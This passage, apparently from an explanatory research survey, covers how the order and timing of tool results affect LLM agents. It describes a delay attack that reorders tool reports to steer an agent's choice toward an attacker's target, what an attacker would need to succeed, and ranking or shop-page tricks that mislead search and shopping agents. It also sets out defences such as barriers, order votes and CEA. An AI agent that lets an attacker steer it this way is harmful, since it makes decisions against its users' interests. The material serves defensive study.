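Sensitivity to order was lower with fewer reports. The researchers removed each of the four reports in turn and tested the remaining three in all six orders. Averaged over these tests, Gemini's corrected mutual information fell from 0.40 to 0.02 bits, and its highest target rate fell from 100% to 32%. Qwen3 remained fairly sensitive, at 0.48 bits. Fewer reports give an attacker fewer orders to choose from. But removing a report also changes the evidence, and the two sets of runs were a month apart, so the experiment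 can't show that the number of reports caused the difference.

The other new tasks gave mixed results. In a task about water supply, three of the four models already chose the target in the natural order, so the attack could add little. In a task about a microgrid, a small local electricity network, the attack made Gemini choose the target 20 percentage points more often, but the margin of error ranged from a 1-point decrease to a 39-point increase. Across the 16 new combinations of model and task, every statistically significant effect of the fixed order was at least 37 points. The experiment was too small to detect modest effects reliably.

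### Reasoning models and live tools

The main experiments with Terra used a low reasoning setting, which lets the model think only briefly before answering. Vashagh and Moafi repeated them with reasoning switched off. The table shows the target rates before and after the fixed attack. The release task is another of the new decisions.

| Task | Reasoning off | Low reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 17% to 100% | 57% to 93% |
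| Microgrid | 33% to 87% | 80% to 90% |
| Tree planting | 0% to 7% | 3% to 3% |

The attack had a smaller effect with low reasoning, mostly because Terra's baseline target rate was higher. Its target rates under attack were similar in both settings. In the tree-planting task, mutual information was higher with low reasoning, at 0.15 bits compared with 0.09. A little reasoning therefore doesn't seem to make the model's choices independent of order.

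More reasoning might protect agents from this attack. Li and colleagues found that models reasoning at length were almost unaffected by the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice exam. Nobody has tested the delay attack on models with that much reasoning, and a limit of 256 tokens per answer restricted how much Claude could reason in these experiments. The results may overstate the danger for agents that think for minutes before acting.

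The tasks are also artificial, and none of them has an objectively correct answer. A shift toward the target shows that order changed the decision, but not that it made the decision worse. As when an agent picks the first seller to reply, the customer may lose nothing if the options are about equally good. Adding reports in which one option is clearly better would show how much harm an attacker could do.

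The researchers simulated delays, without slowing any tool, by calculating the order the delays would produce and replaying the reports in that order. This isolates the effect of order well, but a real attacker would have to predict arrival times that vary from one request to the next and find an agent whose software passes results on as they arrive. It is still unknown whether anyone could do this reliably against a working agent.

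### Four defences

The simplest defence is a barrier, where the agent's software holds all the results until the last one arrives, then gives them to the model together in a canonical order. Delays within the attacker's limit can no longer change the order, but the agent has to wait for the slowest tool. If the software stops waiting at a deadline, it leaves out late results, just as with late offers from sellers.

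A second defence is to shuffle the results randomly, so that the attacker can't predict the order in which the model will read them. A third is an order vote, in which the model decides separately under different orders and the agent uses the most common answer. In the original version, the vote covered all six orders of three reports, and the agent abstained unless at least four gave the same answer.

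The table shows the target rates with the barrier and the vote in the original tasks. Each barrier figure comes from 15 trials and each vote figure from 10.

| Model | Task | Natural order, no defence | Barrier | Order vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Backup | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Shipping | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Backup | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shipping | 0% | 0% | 0% |
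| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Backup | 7% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Shipping | 13% | 27% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Backup | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Shipping | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Both defences stopped the attacks that had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude, but they also changed decisions that nobody had attacked. In the natural order, Claude chose the backup target about half the time, but with the barrier it never did. The vote left Claude undecided in all ten trials because three orders led to A and three to B each time. In the shipping task, Gemini always chose A in the natural order, but the vote gave another option in eight trials and no answer in two. DeepSeek chose the target more often with the barrier than under the attack, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

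A defence that removes the attacker's control over the order can even produce the result the attacker wants without the attacker doing anything. Suppose an agent always chooses B when the reports arrive in their natural order, but 14 of the 24 possible orders lead it to A. Without a defence, an attacker who wants A would have to delay a report to get it. If the designer shuffles the reports, the agent will choose A 58% of the time. If the designer takes a vote over all 24 orders, A will win 14 to 10 every time. With a barrier, the agent will always choose A if the canonical order is one of the 14.

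Qwen3's results in the tree-planting task suggest that this could happen in practice. The model never chose the target at distances 0 to 3 and always did at distances 4 to 6. Nine of the 24 orders are at distances 4 to 6, so shuffling would raise the target rate from 0% to about 38% if Qwen3 responds to the untested orders as it did to the tested ones. A vote would protect Qwen3, because the other 15 orders would outvote these nine.

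The barrier also gives the model all the reports at once instead of one at a time, which can change its decision even if the order stays the same. This may have happened to Claude in the backup task. A designer should therefore compare the agent's choices with and without the defence when there is no attack, and choose the canonical order before seeing which option that order favours.

In the fourth defence, order-invariant synthesis, the model summarizes each result in a separate call, without seeing the others, and a final call makes the decision from the summaries. The attacker's delays therefore can't influence how the model interprets each result. The order in which the final call receives the summaries must also not depend on when they arrived, or delays can still influence the decision.

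In the tree-planting task, this defence prevented steering more consistently than the other three, but it also changed some models' choices when there was no attack. One likely reason is that a model summarizing one report before reading the rest can't predict which details will matter. A soil report might mention occasional flooding, which matters only if another report recommends a tree that can't survive it. Decision models that process each option without access to the others have a similar weakness when the right answer depends on comparing the options.

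Summarizing each report separately also takes more model calls than a barrier or a shuffle, which needs only one. With four reports, it takes five calls, one for each summary and one for the final decision. A vote over all 24 orders takes at least 24 calls, and more if the model reads the reports one at a time. With six reports, separate summaries take seven calls, while a vote over all 720 orders takes at least 720. The software can start each summary as soon as its report arrives, so the summaries may add little waiting time despite the extra computation.

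Vashagh and Moafi suggest reducing this cost by summarizing each result separately and asking for further analysis only when the evidence conflicts or the decision is uncertain. They haven't tested this. Judging uncertainty from a single run could be risky, because Qwen3 chose one option in every trial with one order and a different option in every trial with another.

Controlling the order also doesn't protect against a tool that returns malicious text. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) showed that an attacker can craft a single passage to take over a model's answer wherever it appears among the other passages.

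## Search agents that act before all results are in

In the delay experiments, every agent eventually read the same reports. A search agent can look for more information while results are still arriving, so a delay can also change what it finds. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, an October 2026 study from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes two runs of an agent that had to compare the death dates of film directors. Both runs received the same six documents, and each could make one search after the second document arrived. A page about one film named its director, K. Subash, but the six documents did not include his biography.

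In one run, the agent had Subash's name early, searched for him, retrieved his biography and answered correctly. In the other run, the name came too late, so the agent used its search to identify the director and had none left to look up the date. The researchers call this temporal evidence selection, because when documents arrive determines which of them can guide the next search.

Designers let agents act early to save time. In 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that waited for each group of helper agents to finish, and called this waiting a bottleneck. OpenAI's current multi-agent service can pass on each tool result as soon as it is ready, and OpenAI recommends this for work that involves many tools. The agent in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts work on partial information and revises its tool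 calls later. This made commercial models 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy.

### Replaying the same documents

The Singapore researchers used questions that require facts from several documents, drawn from three public datasets (2Wiki, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). For each question, they removed one necessary document from the agent's packet but left it in a searchable collection of more than 100,000 paragraphs. The six documents in the packet were the other necessary ones and some irrelevant ones. The search engine always returned the same five documents for the same query, so two runs could retrieve different documents only if the agent made different decisions.

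They replayed each packet twice in each of eight orders: the original, the five that swap two neighbouring documents, one that swaps the first and second halves, and the reverse. The agent had to search or answer after two documents or after all six. An agent that acted early still received the remaining documents before its final answer. They ran most of the tests on DeepSeek V4 Flash and repeated many of them on GPT-5.6 Luna.

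The researchers measured the disagreement between two runs as the share of documents retrieved by either run that only one of them retrieved. If each run retrieves five documents and they have three in common, four of the seven different documents appear in only one run, so the disagreement is 57%. If one run searches and the other doesn't, the disagreement is 100%.

They then subtracted the variation between runs with the same order, and did the same for final answers. On 2Wiki questions that follow a single chain of facts, agents that acted before all results were in gave different answers in 14.4% of pairs of runs with the same order and 26.6% of pairs with different orders, so order accounts for about 12 percentage points.

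A test on the live web could hardly detect an effect of delivery order. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. In a typical pair of reports, the cited web addresses overlapped by just over 1%. Because repeated runs already differed by nearly 99%, changing the delivery order could add at most about one percentage point to that difference.

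### Early searches and their lasting effects

When the agents acted after two documents, the order of the documents added 11.6 to 23.8 points of disagreement in what they retrieved, depending on the model and the type of question. When they waited for all six, there was little disagreement beyond the normal variation between repeated runs.

Sorting the documents received so far doesn't solve the problem. On the single-chain 2Wiki questions, DeepSeek showed 21.6 points of excess disagreement when it read the first two documents in the order they arrived, and 21.7 points when it read them in a canonical order. Sorting can change the order in which the agent reads its documents, but it can't supply one that hasn't arrived. In the example, an agent without the film page doesn't know the director's name, however its other documents are arranged.

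The average excess of 21.7 points understates the effect of reading different documents. Five of the eight orders begin with the same two documents, so after sorting, the agent read identical text in 10 of the 28 pairs of orders. All the excess must come from the other 18 pairs, which average about 34 points.

The difference persisted after every agent had received the same six documents. The researchers asked the early agents what they would do next, without carrying out the search, and the proposals differed by 5.5 to 14.7 points more than repeat variation. On the single-chain questions, the agents differed mainly in whether they wanted to search at all. Some of this is sensible, since an agent that has already found the missing biography has less reason to keep looking.

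GPT-5.6 Luna then ran a real second search on 100 of these questions. Across everything it retrieved, excess disagreement was 10.4 points when it had made its first decision early and 2.4 points when it had waited.

### When waiting improves the answer

The table shows how often DeepSeek answered correctly with one search when it took notes on each document in turn and when it read the available documents all at once.

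| Questions | Notes, acts after 2 | Notes, waits for 6 | All at once, acts after 2 | All at once, waits for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki, comparing two chains | 59.5% | 89.8% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| 2Wiki, single chain | 21.5% | 38.8% | 15.7% | 11.3% |
| HotpotQA | 34.5% | 38.1% | 29.2% | 20.3% |
| MuSiQue | 27.1% | 26.1% | 18.8% | 13.3% |

With notes, waiting greatly improved accuracy on both kinds of 2Wiki question but had no clear effect on the other two collections. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern. The gain was largest when the agent had to compare two chains, because only 14% of its early searches found the missing document, compared with 95% after waiting. The agent that searched early was right on 59.5% of these questions, below the 68% that DeepSeek reached without any documents on a sample of 100 such questions.

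When DeepSeek read everything at once, waiting made it less accurate on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and the single-chain questions. After reading six documents, it often didn't notice that anything was missing, and on the two-chain questions it almost never searched. GPT-5.6 Luna had this problem less, and waiting improved its accuracy on 2Wiki with either way of reading.

When the agent was allowed a second search, acting early no longer lowered its accuracy. On the 100 single-chain questions, GPT-5.6 Luna was correct 43.6% of the time when it acted early and 40.9% when it waited. It averaged 1.54 searches per run when it acted early, compared with 1.13 when it waited. Much of the harm from acting early therefore seems to come from wasting a scarce search. A designer who can allow more searches might prefer an agent that acts early, but the evidence behind its answers will depend more on when results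 arrive.

Waiting also doesn't make an agent's answers repeatable, so it doesn't help someone who reruns the agent to check them. When DeepSeek waited, its answers to the single-chain questions differed in 26.5% of pairs of runs with different orders, compared with 26.6% when it acted early. But disagreement between runs with the same order rose from 14.4% to 25.2%. Waiting removed nearly all the disagreement due to order, but random variation grew by almost as much.

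On longer tasks, *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received their helpers' results one at a time with agents that received them all together. Average success over 200 tasks was 26.0% with separate results and 29.7% with a single batch. All nine models did worse with separate results, by 1 to 6 points. In one run, the main agent announced its final answer while a helper still had a required file, and the shutdown cancelled the helper before it could deliver the file.

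### The cost of forcing invariance too early

A designer might want an agent to act after reading a fixed number of documents, without their order affecting what it does. Such an agent may have to ignore useful information. Suppose there are two documents, a general page about a film and a credits page that names either Ann or Ben as the director, and the agent acts after reading one of them. It needs the director's biography and has one search, which can retrieve either Ann's biography or Ben's, but not both.

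If the page naming Ann arrives first, the agent should search for Ann. But an order-invariant agent must search for Ann with the same probability as if the general page had arrived first. The same argument applies to the page naming Ben. Since the general page is identical in both packets, the agent must search for Ann with the same probability after reading Ann's name, Ben's name or neither. It can't use the name, so it finds the right biography only half the time on average.

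The researchers generalize this to a lower bound on the average loss, where the loss in each case is how much worse the agent does than the best possible action for that packet:

$$\text{average loss}\ge \max(0,\ \Gamma-\rho\varepsilon).$$

- $\Gamma$ is the lowest average loss that the agent could achieve by taking the same action for every packet.
- $\varepsilon$ is how much the agent's probabilities may change between two possible sets of early documents from the same packet. Strict invariance means $\varepsilon=0$.
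- $\rho$ measures how closely the cases are connected. Two sets of early documents are one step apart if they can come from the same packet, and $\rho$ is the average number of steps from the cases to the set that is closest to them overall.

In the example, the two cases are those where the credits arrive first. Always searching for Ann fails in half of them, so $\Gamma=1/2$. Each page of credits is one step from the general page, so $\rho=1$. With strict invariance, the average loss is at least 1/2. If the designer allows $\varepsilon=0.2$, the agent can search for Ann 50% of the time after the general page, 70% after her name and 30% after Ben's. It then fails 30% of the time when it has read the name, which is the minimum under the bound. With ten possible directors and strict invariance, it would fail at least 90% of the time.

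The bound doesn't apply to an agent that waits for both pages, because such an agent can always search for the right director and has the same information in either order. The bound is trivial if one search would serve every packet equally well, because $\Gamma$ is then zero.

### Waiting for each part of the question

The researchers' remedy, Confluent Evidence Acquisition (CEA), replaces the fixed number of documents with a condition for each part of the question. It works as follows:

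1. Before delivery, the system divides the question into one or more subquestions and assigns each expected document to one of them.
2. The model starts on a subquestion when all its documents have arrived, even if documents for another are missing. It reads them in a fixed order and keeps separate notes for each subquestion.
3. For each subquestion, the model either proposes a search or gives an answer.
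4. If only one search is available, it goes to the highest-priority subquestion that asks for one. The system sets the priorities before delivery, and the search can start once every subquestion with a higher priority has declined it.
5. The search result goes only to the subquestion that requested it. When all the answers are ready, the model combines them in a fixed order.

Suppose a question compares the birthplaces of a director and an actor, both biographies are missing, and the agent can run only one search for them. The director's documents may arrive first in one run and the actor's in another. If the search went to the subquestion whose request came first, the agent would retrieve the director's biography in one run and the actor's in the other. CEA uses the search for the director's biography in both runs if the director has priority.

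The researchers tested this rule with GPT-5.6 Luna by removing a necessary document from each side of 100 two-part questions. Both sides then requested the search in more than 80% of runs. With fixed priorities, excess disagreement in the retrieved documents was -0.5 points. It rose to 21.1 points when the search went to whichever side requested it first, although the requests themselves hardly depended on order. Accuracy barely changed, from 74.5% to 74.1%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

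**What the proof assumes.** The researchers proved that under CEA, every combination of decisions, searches and final answer has the same probability in every delivery order. Individual runs can still differ by chance. The proof requires a fixed plan, a search engine that always returns the same results for the same query, and a model whose response probabilities depend only on the text of the request and its settings. The last two conditions could fail if a live search engine's results changed while the agent was waiting or if a hosted model was updated.

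In a more realistic test, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the plan from the question alone, and the system assigned each document to the subquestion whose initial search had found it. Excess disagreement in later searches was 0.6 points on 2Wiki, -0.2 on HotpotQA and 1.0 on MuSiQue. It was 19.8, 14.3 and 7.9 points higher, respectively, for agents that acted after two documents. CEA raised accuracy from 38.5% to 51.1% on 2Wiki and from 38.9% to 42.5% on HotpotQA, but left it at 26.8% on MuSiQue.

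CEA was not clearly more accurate on any of the three collections than an agent that waited for all the documents. For most questions, CEA also waited, because its plan had only one subquestion and the model couldn't start until every document had arrived. The plan had two subquestions for only 38 of the 100 questions from 2Wiki, 5 from HotpotQA and 8 from MuSiQue. The HotpotQA and MuSiQue results are therefore mostly evidence that waiting works.

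CEA can save time on questions with two subquestions. With it, GPT-5.6 Luna made its first decision 8.7 seconds earlier than when it waited for all the documents. The final answer still needed both parts, so it arrived only slightly sooner, after 26.5 seconds instead of 27.3. Separate notes gave a larger saving, reducing the text the model had to read by 40% compared with shared notes, with about the same accuracy.

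### What an attacker would need

The Singapore study measures reliability and does not test an attack. The researchers did not choose the eight orders to make the agent retrieve a particular document or give a particular answer. Vashagh and Moafi's experiments show that delays can steer a decision when the evidence is fixed, but steering a search agent involves more steps.

An attacker would need an agent that searches before all its results arrive, and enough control over delivery to decide which results the agent has seen by then. They would also have to predict the agent's query and know that the results of that query would favour their target. Even then, the answer might not change, because different searches often lead to the same one. When DeepSeek acted early on the two-chain 2Wiki questions, excess disagreement was 21.5 points in the retrieved documents but only 2.5 points in the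 answers.

Stopping an agent from finding something would probably be easier than steering it. In the opening example, delaying Subash's name was enough to make the agent waste its only search. A tester could measure this the same way as steering, with a missed document as the target outcome.

An attacker who controls the ranking of search results may be able to exploit order more easily. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, let ten models search a collection of invented facts. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer chosen in advance. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first instead of the other, nine of the models gave that answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The result for the tenth was unclear because of missing responses. When the models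 received all the evidence in full without searching, only one showed a detectable order effect.

The order partly determined which documents the models read. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the right document, but gave it in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the right document, so making an agent read more won't always help. These documents contradicted each other, whereas the Singapore study varied only the documents' arrival times.

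A shop can also exploit early decisions by putting a fact where the agent may not look before it buys. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built a test shop whose search results showed the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the user wanted appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6 Terra, set to reason only briefly, made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 trials, each time buying the product whose search result showed the basic version's price. The shop didn't need to delay any messages, and the agent could have opened the product's page before deciding.

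CEA would stop an attacker from using modest delays to choose which subquestion gets the search. But if the attacker withholds a document completely, the subquestion that needs it can never start unless the designer sets a deadline after which the search can go ahead without that document.

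## Evidence that arrives one piece at a time

Before it acts, an agent may have to estimate how likely it is that a seller is honest or a drug works. By the Bayesian standard, the order of the evidence should not change the estimated probability. Researchers have tested this by giving language models the same evidence in different orders and asking for predictions or probabilities. The order effects they measured directly are real but mostly small.

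### How people adjust a belief

In the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992, a belief $S$ runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and each item of evidence has a strength $s$ from -1 to 1. When someone judges whether a claim is true, item $k$ changes the belief as follows:

$$S_k=\begin{cases}S_{k-1}+\alpha\,S_{k-1}\,s_k & \text{if } s_k\le 0\\ S_{k-1}+\beta\,(1-S_{k-1})\,s_k & \text{if } s_k>0\end{cases}$$

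Here $\alpha$ is the person's sensitivity to evidence against the claim, and $\beta$ is their sensitivity to evidence for it. Evidence against the claim removes a share of the current belief, so it lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Evidence for the claim raises the belief by a share of the gap between it and certainty.

Suppose the starting belief is 0.5, both sensitivities are 1, and there are two items with strengths 0.6 and -0.6.

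- With the favourable item first, the belief rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32.
- With the unfavourable item first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68.

The later item has more influence in both cases, which is a recency effect. The gap between the two results is 0.36, the product of the two strengths, and is the same for any starting belief. If both items favour the claim, order makes no difference, because each one multiplies the remaining doubt by a fixed factor. The model therefore predicts order effects only when the evidence is mixed.

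It also predicts that people who give an opinion after every item will show recency, while people who hear a short, simple series and answer once at the end will show primacy. A language model can likewise state a belief after each item and keep that statement in its input, or read a finished list and answer once.

### Twenty observations in three orders

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared language models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for predicting an unknown curve from a few points. Its prediction at a new point $x$ is

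$$\hat f(x)=\mathbf{k}^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ lists the observed values, $K$ contains the similarity of each pair of observed points, $\mathbf{k}$ contains the similarity of $x$ to each of them, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Putting the observations in a different order rearranges $\mathbf{k}$, $K$ and $\mathbf{y}$ in the same way, so the prediction stays the same. The same is true of the method's uncertainty.

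The researchers showed a language model 20 points on a curve one at a time, with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order. They ran each order 60 times, on six types of curve. After each new point, they gave the model all the points so far and asked it to predict the curve at 41 places. They measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to the digits of its answers.

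The language model's confidence fell at first and later recovered, reaching its lowest point sooner when the informative points came first. The Gaussian process grew steadily more certain in all three orders, though at different speeds. Lei and Cooper point out that an extra observation can only rule out curves, so the language model's falling confidence can't reflect a growing number of possibilities. But a sensible reasoner can lose confidence after a surprise, for example when a point rules out the type of curve that had seemed most likely.

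Order sensitivity is fairly tested by comparing predictions after all 20 points. Earlier differences don't count, because after five points, for example, the model has seen different points in each order. After all 20, the Gaussian process is in the same state whatever the order was, but the language model can still give different results. This shows that the language model's predictions are not always order-invariant, but not how large the differences usually are.

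### One strong result in four positions

Igoe, Grand and colleagues measured the size of the effect in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026). They gave models short summaries of real experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, such as that a drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a type of cancer cell. In one test, they put a highly relevant result that supported the hypothesis at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and stayed in the same order.

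They measured the difference in decibans, a unit for the weight of evidence. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. Ten decibans of evidence multiply the odds by 10, three roughly double them, and one multiplies them by 1.26, which raises a probability of 50% to about 56%.

The table shows each model's belief when the strong result came first, minus its average belief when the result came later. The last column applies this difference to a belief of 50%. Ibis0 is a set of Qwen3 models that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities.

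| Model | Difference (decibans) | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | -0.03 | -0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | -0.27 | -0.37 to -0.18 | 48.4% |
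| Ibis0, reasoning | -0.27 | -0.34 to -0.21 | 48.4% |

Four models gave the strong result more weight when it came first, two gave it slightly more weight when it came later, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear average effect. Even the largest effect would rarely change a decision. If the classifier acts whenever its belief is above 50%, moving the strong result to the front would change its decision only when its belief would otherwise have been between about 44% and 50%.

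Having the models write out their reasoning before answering reduced the first-position advantage by 0.49 decibans for Qwen3 and 0.45 for Ibis0. This brought Qwen3's position effect closer to zero, but Ibis0 went from a small primacy effect to a slightly larger preference for later positions, so reasoning did not reliably remove the effect.

Accurate probabilities didn't guarantee consistency either. Among the Ibis0 models, the classifier made the most accurate forecasts, but it had the largest position effect of all seven models.

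This test may understate how much order can matter. Opposite shifts on individual questions can cancel out in its averages. It also surrounds one strong result with neutral ones, whereas the belief-adjustment model predicts order effects when strong items conflict. Igoe and colleagues did show models a supporting result and a matching opposing result in both orders, but they averaged the two orders to cancel any order effect. They were testing whether the combined effect of the two results equaled the sum of their separate effects. The difference was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning.

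That comparison suggests a defence, although the researchers didn't test it as one. A designer could ask the model about each result separately, convert the answers to Bayes factors and multiply them in ordinary software, so that the order of the results couldn't affect the answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that answer might be close to the one the model would give after reading all the results together. But multiplying the factors is correct only if the results are conditionally independent.

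### Stock orders after a change in profit

Earlier conditions can also affect decisions they have no bearing on. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested this in *Large Language Newsvendor* with a classic problem in which a shop orders stock before it knows the demand and can't recover the cost of unsold units. Each unit sells for 12 francs, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300.

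When a unit costs 3 francs, the shop gains 9 francs on each extra unit that sells and loses 3 on each that doesn't. It should therefore increase its order until the chance of selling the last unit falls to 25%, which happens at 225 units. When a unit costs 9 francs, the same reasoning gives 75 units. The models played repeated rounds with feedback, starting with the high-profit condition in one sequence and the low-profit condition in the other.

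The researchers argue that the first condition shaped later behaviour. When GPT-4 started with high profits, it moved its order toward the previous round's demand 77.5% of the time in the first four rounds, and 80.0% early in the low-profit phase that followed. But a model with a constant tendency to chase recent demand would produce the same figures whichever condition came first.

A better test compares the same condition in the two sequences. The researchers' anchoring scores make this possible, because they measure how far the average order moved from average demand toward the best order. Converting the scores back into units gives these approximate averages:

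| Model | High profit, faced first | High profit, faced second | Low profit, faced first | Low profit, faced second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 181 | 184 | 172 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 180 | 172 | 158 | 179 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 150 | 160 | 157 |
| Best order | 225 | 225 | 75 | 75 |

GPT-4o's orders fit the researchers' explanation. It ordered less in the high-profit condition if it had already faced low profits, and more in the low-profit condition if it had already faced high ones. The other two models show no consistent pattern of this kind. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, because each condition was repeated ten times and the models react to recent demand.

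GPT-4o's difference of 21 units in the low-profit condition would cost about 80 francs per round on average, since an order of 158 units loses about 20 francs and an order of 179 loses about 100. The best order earns roughly 115 francs, so most of the shortfall comes from ordering far too much in both sequences.

This tests whether a model can set aside a history that is irrelevant because the prompt states the costs and the range of demand. It isn't strictly a test of order, because a model in the first phase hasn't yet seen the second condition. All three models are also several generations old. People carry beliefs over in a similar way. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, found that participants who ended one task 10 points more confident in an AI system's accuracy began a different task 3 to 4 points more confident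 in it.

### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

Some studies keep the order of the evidence fixed and test whether a model updates like a Bayesian. They use the martingale property, under which a reasoner's expected future belief equals its current belief. For example, a reasoner that expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today.

In the earlier seller example, a favourable report multiplied the odds of honesty by 3 and an unfavourable one by 1/2. This fits a reporter who gives a favourable report on 60% of honest sellers and 20% of dishonest ones. An agent that starts with a 50% probability that the seller is honest should expect a favourable report 40% of the time, which would raise that probability to 75%, and an unfavourable one 60% of the time, which would lower it to 33%. The average probability after the report is $0.4\times 0.75+0.6\times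 0.333=0.5$, the same as before it.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measurement. They collected a model's beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions, then fitted the line

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 b_{\text{before}}+\text{error}.$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief of 80% moves up on average by 6 percentage points more than a belief of 20%.

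The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. They used another language model to estimate the beliefs expressed in the text. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 settings. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. On forecasts, models with scores further from zero tended to be less accurate.

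This is not a test of order sensitivity, because the researchers never presented the same evidence in two orders. They measured how beliefs changed during a model's own reasoning. A system can also pass either test and fail the other:

- An agent that updates correctly on the first report and ignores the second has the martingale property, since its belief after the first report never changes. But it ends at 75% if the favourable report comes first and at 33% if the unfavourable one does.
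- An agent that squares every Bayes factor reaches the same belief in any order. But starting from 50%, it goes to 90% after a favourable report and to 20% after an unfavourable one, for an average of 48%, so it violates the martingale property.

The score also depends on accurate measurements of belief. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, showed that measurement noise can make a rational agent appear to overreact. If a measurement of the earlier belief is too high by chance, the change that follows looks too low, which pushes the slope below zero. If true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, a rational agent's expected slope is $-0.01/0.05=-0.2$ instead of 0. Such noise would have lowered He and colleagues' scores, so it can't explain why they were positive.

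After correcting for noise, Akke and colleagues found that five models overreacted to new data when choosing chemistry and biology experiments. Igoe and colleagues also found overreaction in every model they tested, though in one the effect was small enough to be due to chance. These results don't necessarily contradict the entrenchment finding, because a model can stick to its opinion while reasoning alone and still give too much weight to a new result. Overreaction doesn't necessarily produce order effects. The agent that squares every Bayes factor overreacts, but it reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in.

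### Receiving a task over several turns

Splitting information into stages can affect a model's performance even if the order stays the same. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) revealed complete instructions for tasks such as writing code piece by piece over a simulated conversation. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received everything in one message.

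To check whether splitting an instruction had damaged its meaning, the researchers also put the same pieces in a single message. The models then did almost as well as with the original instructions, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several messages. Models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and kept relying on that answer after later messages had contradicted it. Gemini 3.6 Flash may have had a related problem in the delay experiments, where an attack changed its choice only when it read the tool results one by one.

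This experiment compares one message with several, so it doesn't show that a different order of messages would lead to a different answer. But early commitment gives the first messages extra influence, and someone who controls them might exploit that. Designers can reduce the risk by having the agent collect all the requirements, then start again from a single message containing them. In the same study, repeating all the earlier pieces at the end of the conversation recovered part of the loss.

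### Choosing the evidence instead of its order

Someone who controls a news feed or search engine can usually decide which documents an agent reads and in what order. An experiment that changes both at once can't show which one changed the agent's choice. The first version of *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (Rana Muhammad Usman, 2026) had this problem because it varied the selection and order of social media posts together. The posts for each side also came from separate sets, so they could differ in relevance and rhetoric.

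The October 2026 version, *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, separates the two. An agent read 50 posts about remote work, five at a time, and then recommended an office-based, hybrid or remote-first policy. All the posts came from one pool, balanced for the strength of their opinions and the intensity of their language. None contained instructions to the agent.

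In the selection test, the agent read 10 neutral posts plus either 40 in favour of office work or 40 in favour of remote work. Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, chose the remote-first policy in all 50 trials with the remote-work posts. With the office-work posts, it chose the hybrid policy instead in 34 of 50 trials, an average shift of 0.68 steps on a scale where neighbouring policies are one step apart.

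In the order test, every agent read the same 20 office-work posts, 20 remote-work posts and 10 neutral ones. Llama's average recommendation was only 0.06 steps closer to office work when the office-work posts came last than when the remote-work posts did, and the difference was not statistically significant. A second model, Gemma 4, chose the hybrid policy every time in both tests.

The order result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the selection experiment, Llama also chose remote-first in all 50 trials with a balanced mix of posts, so its choice was probably far from switching when Usman reordered the same kind of mix. Gemma's choice never changed. A more sensitive test would reorder a mix that produces split recommendations, such as the one that resulted in 34 for hybrid and 16 for remote-first.

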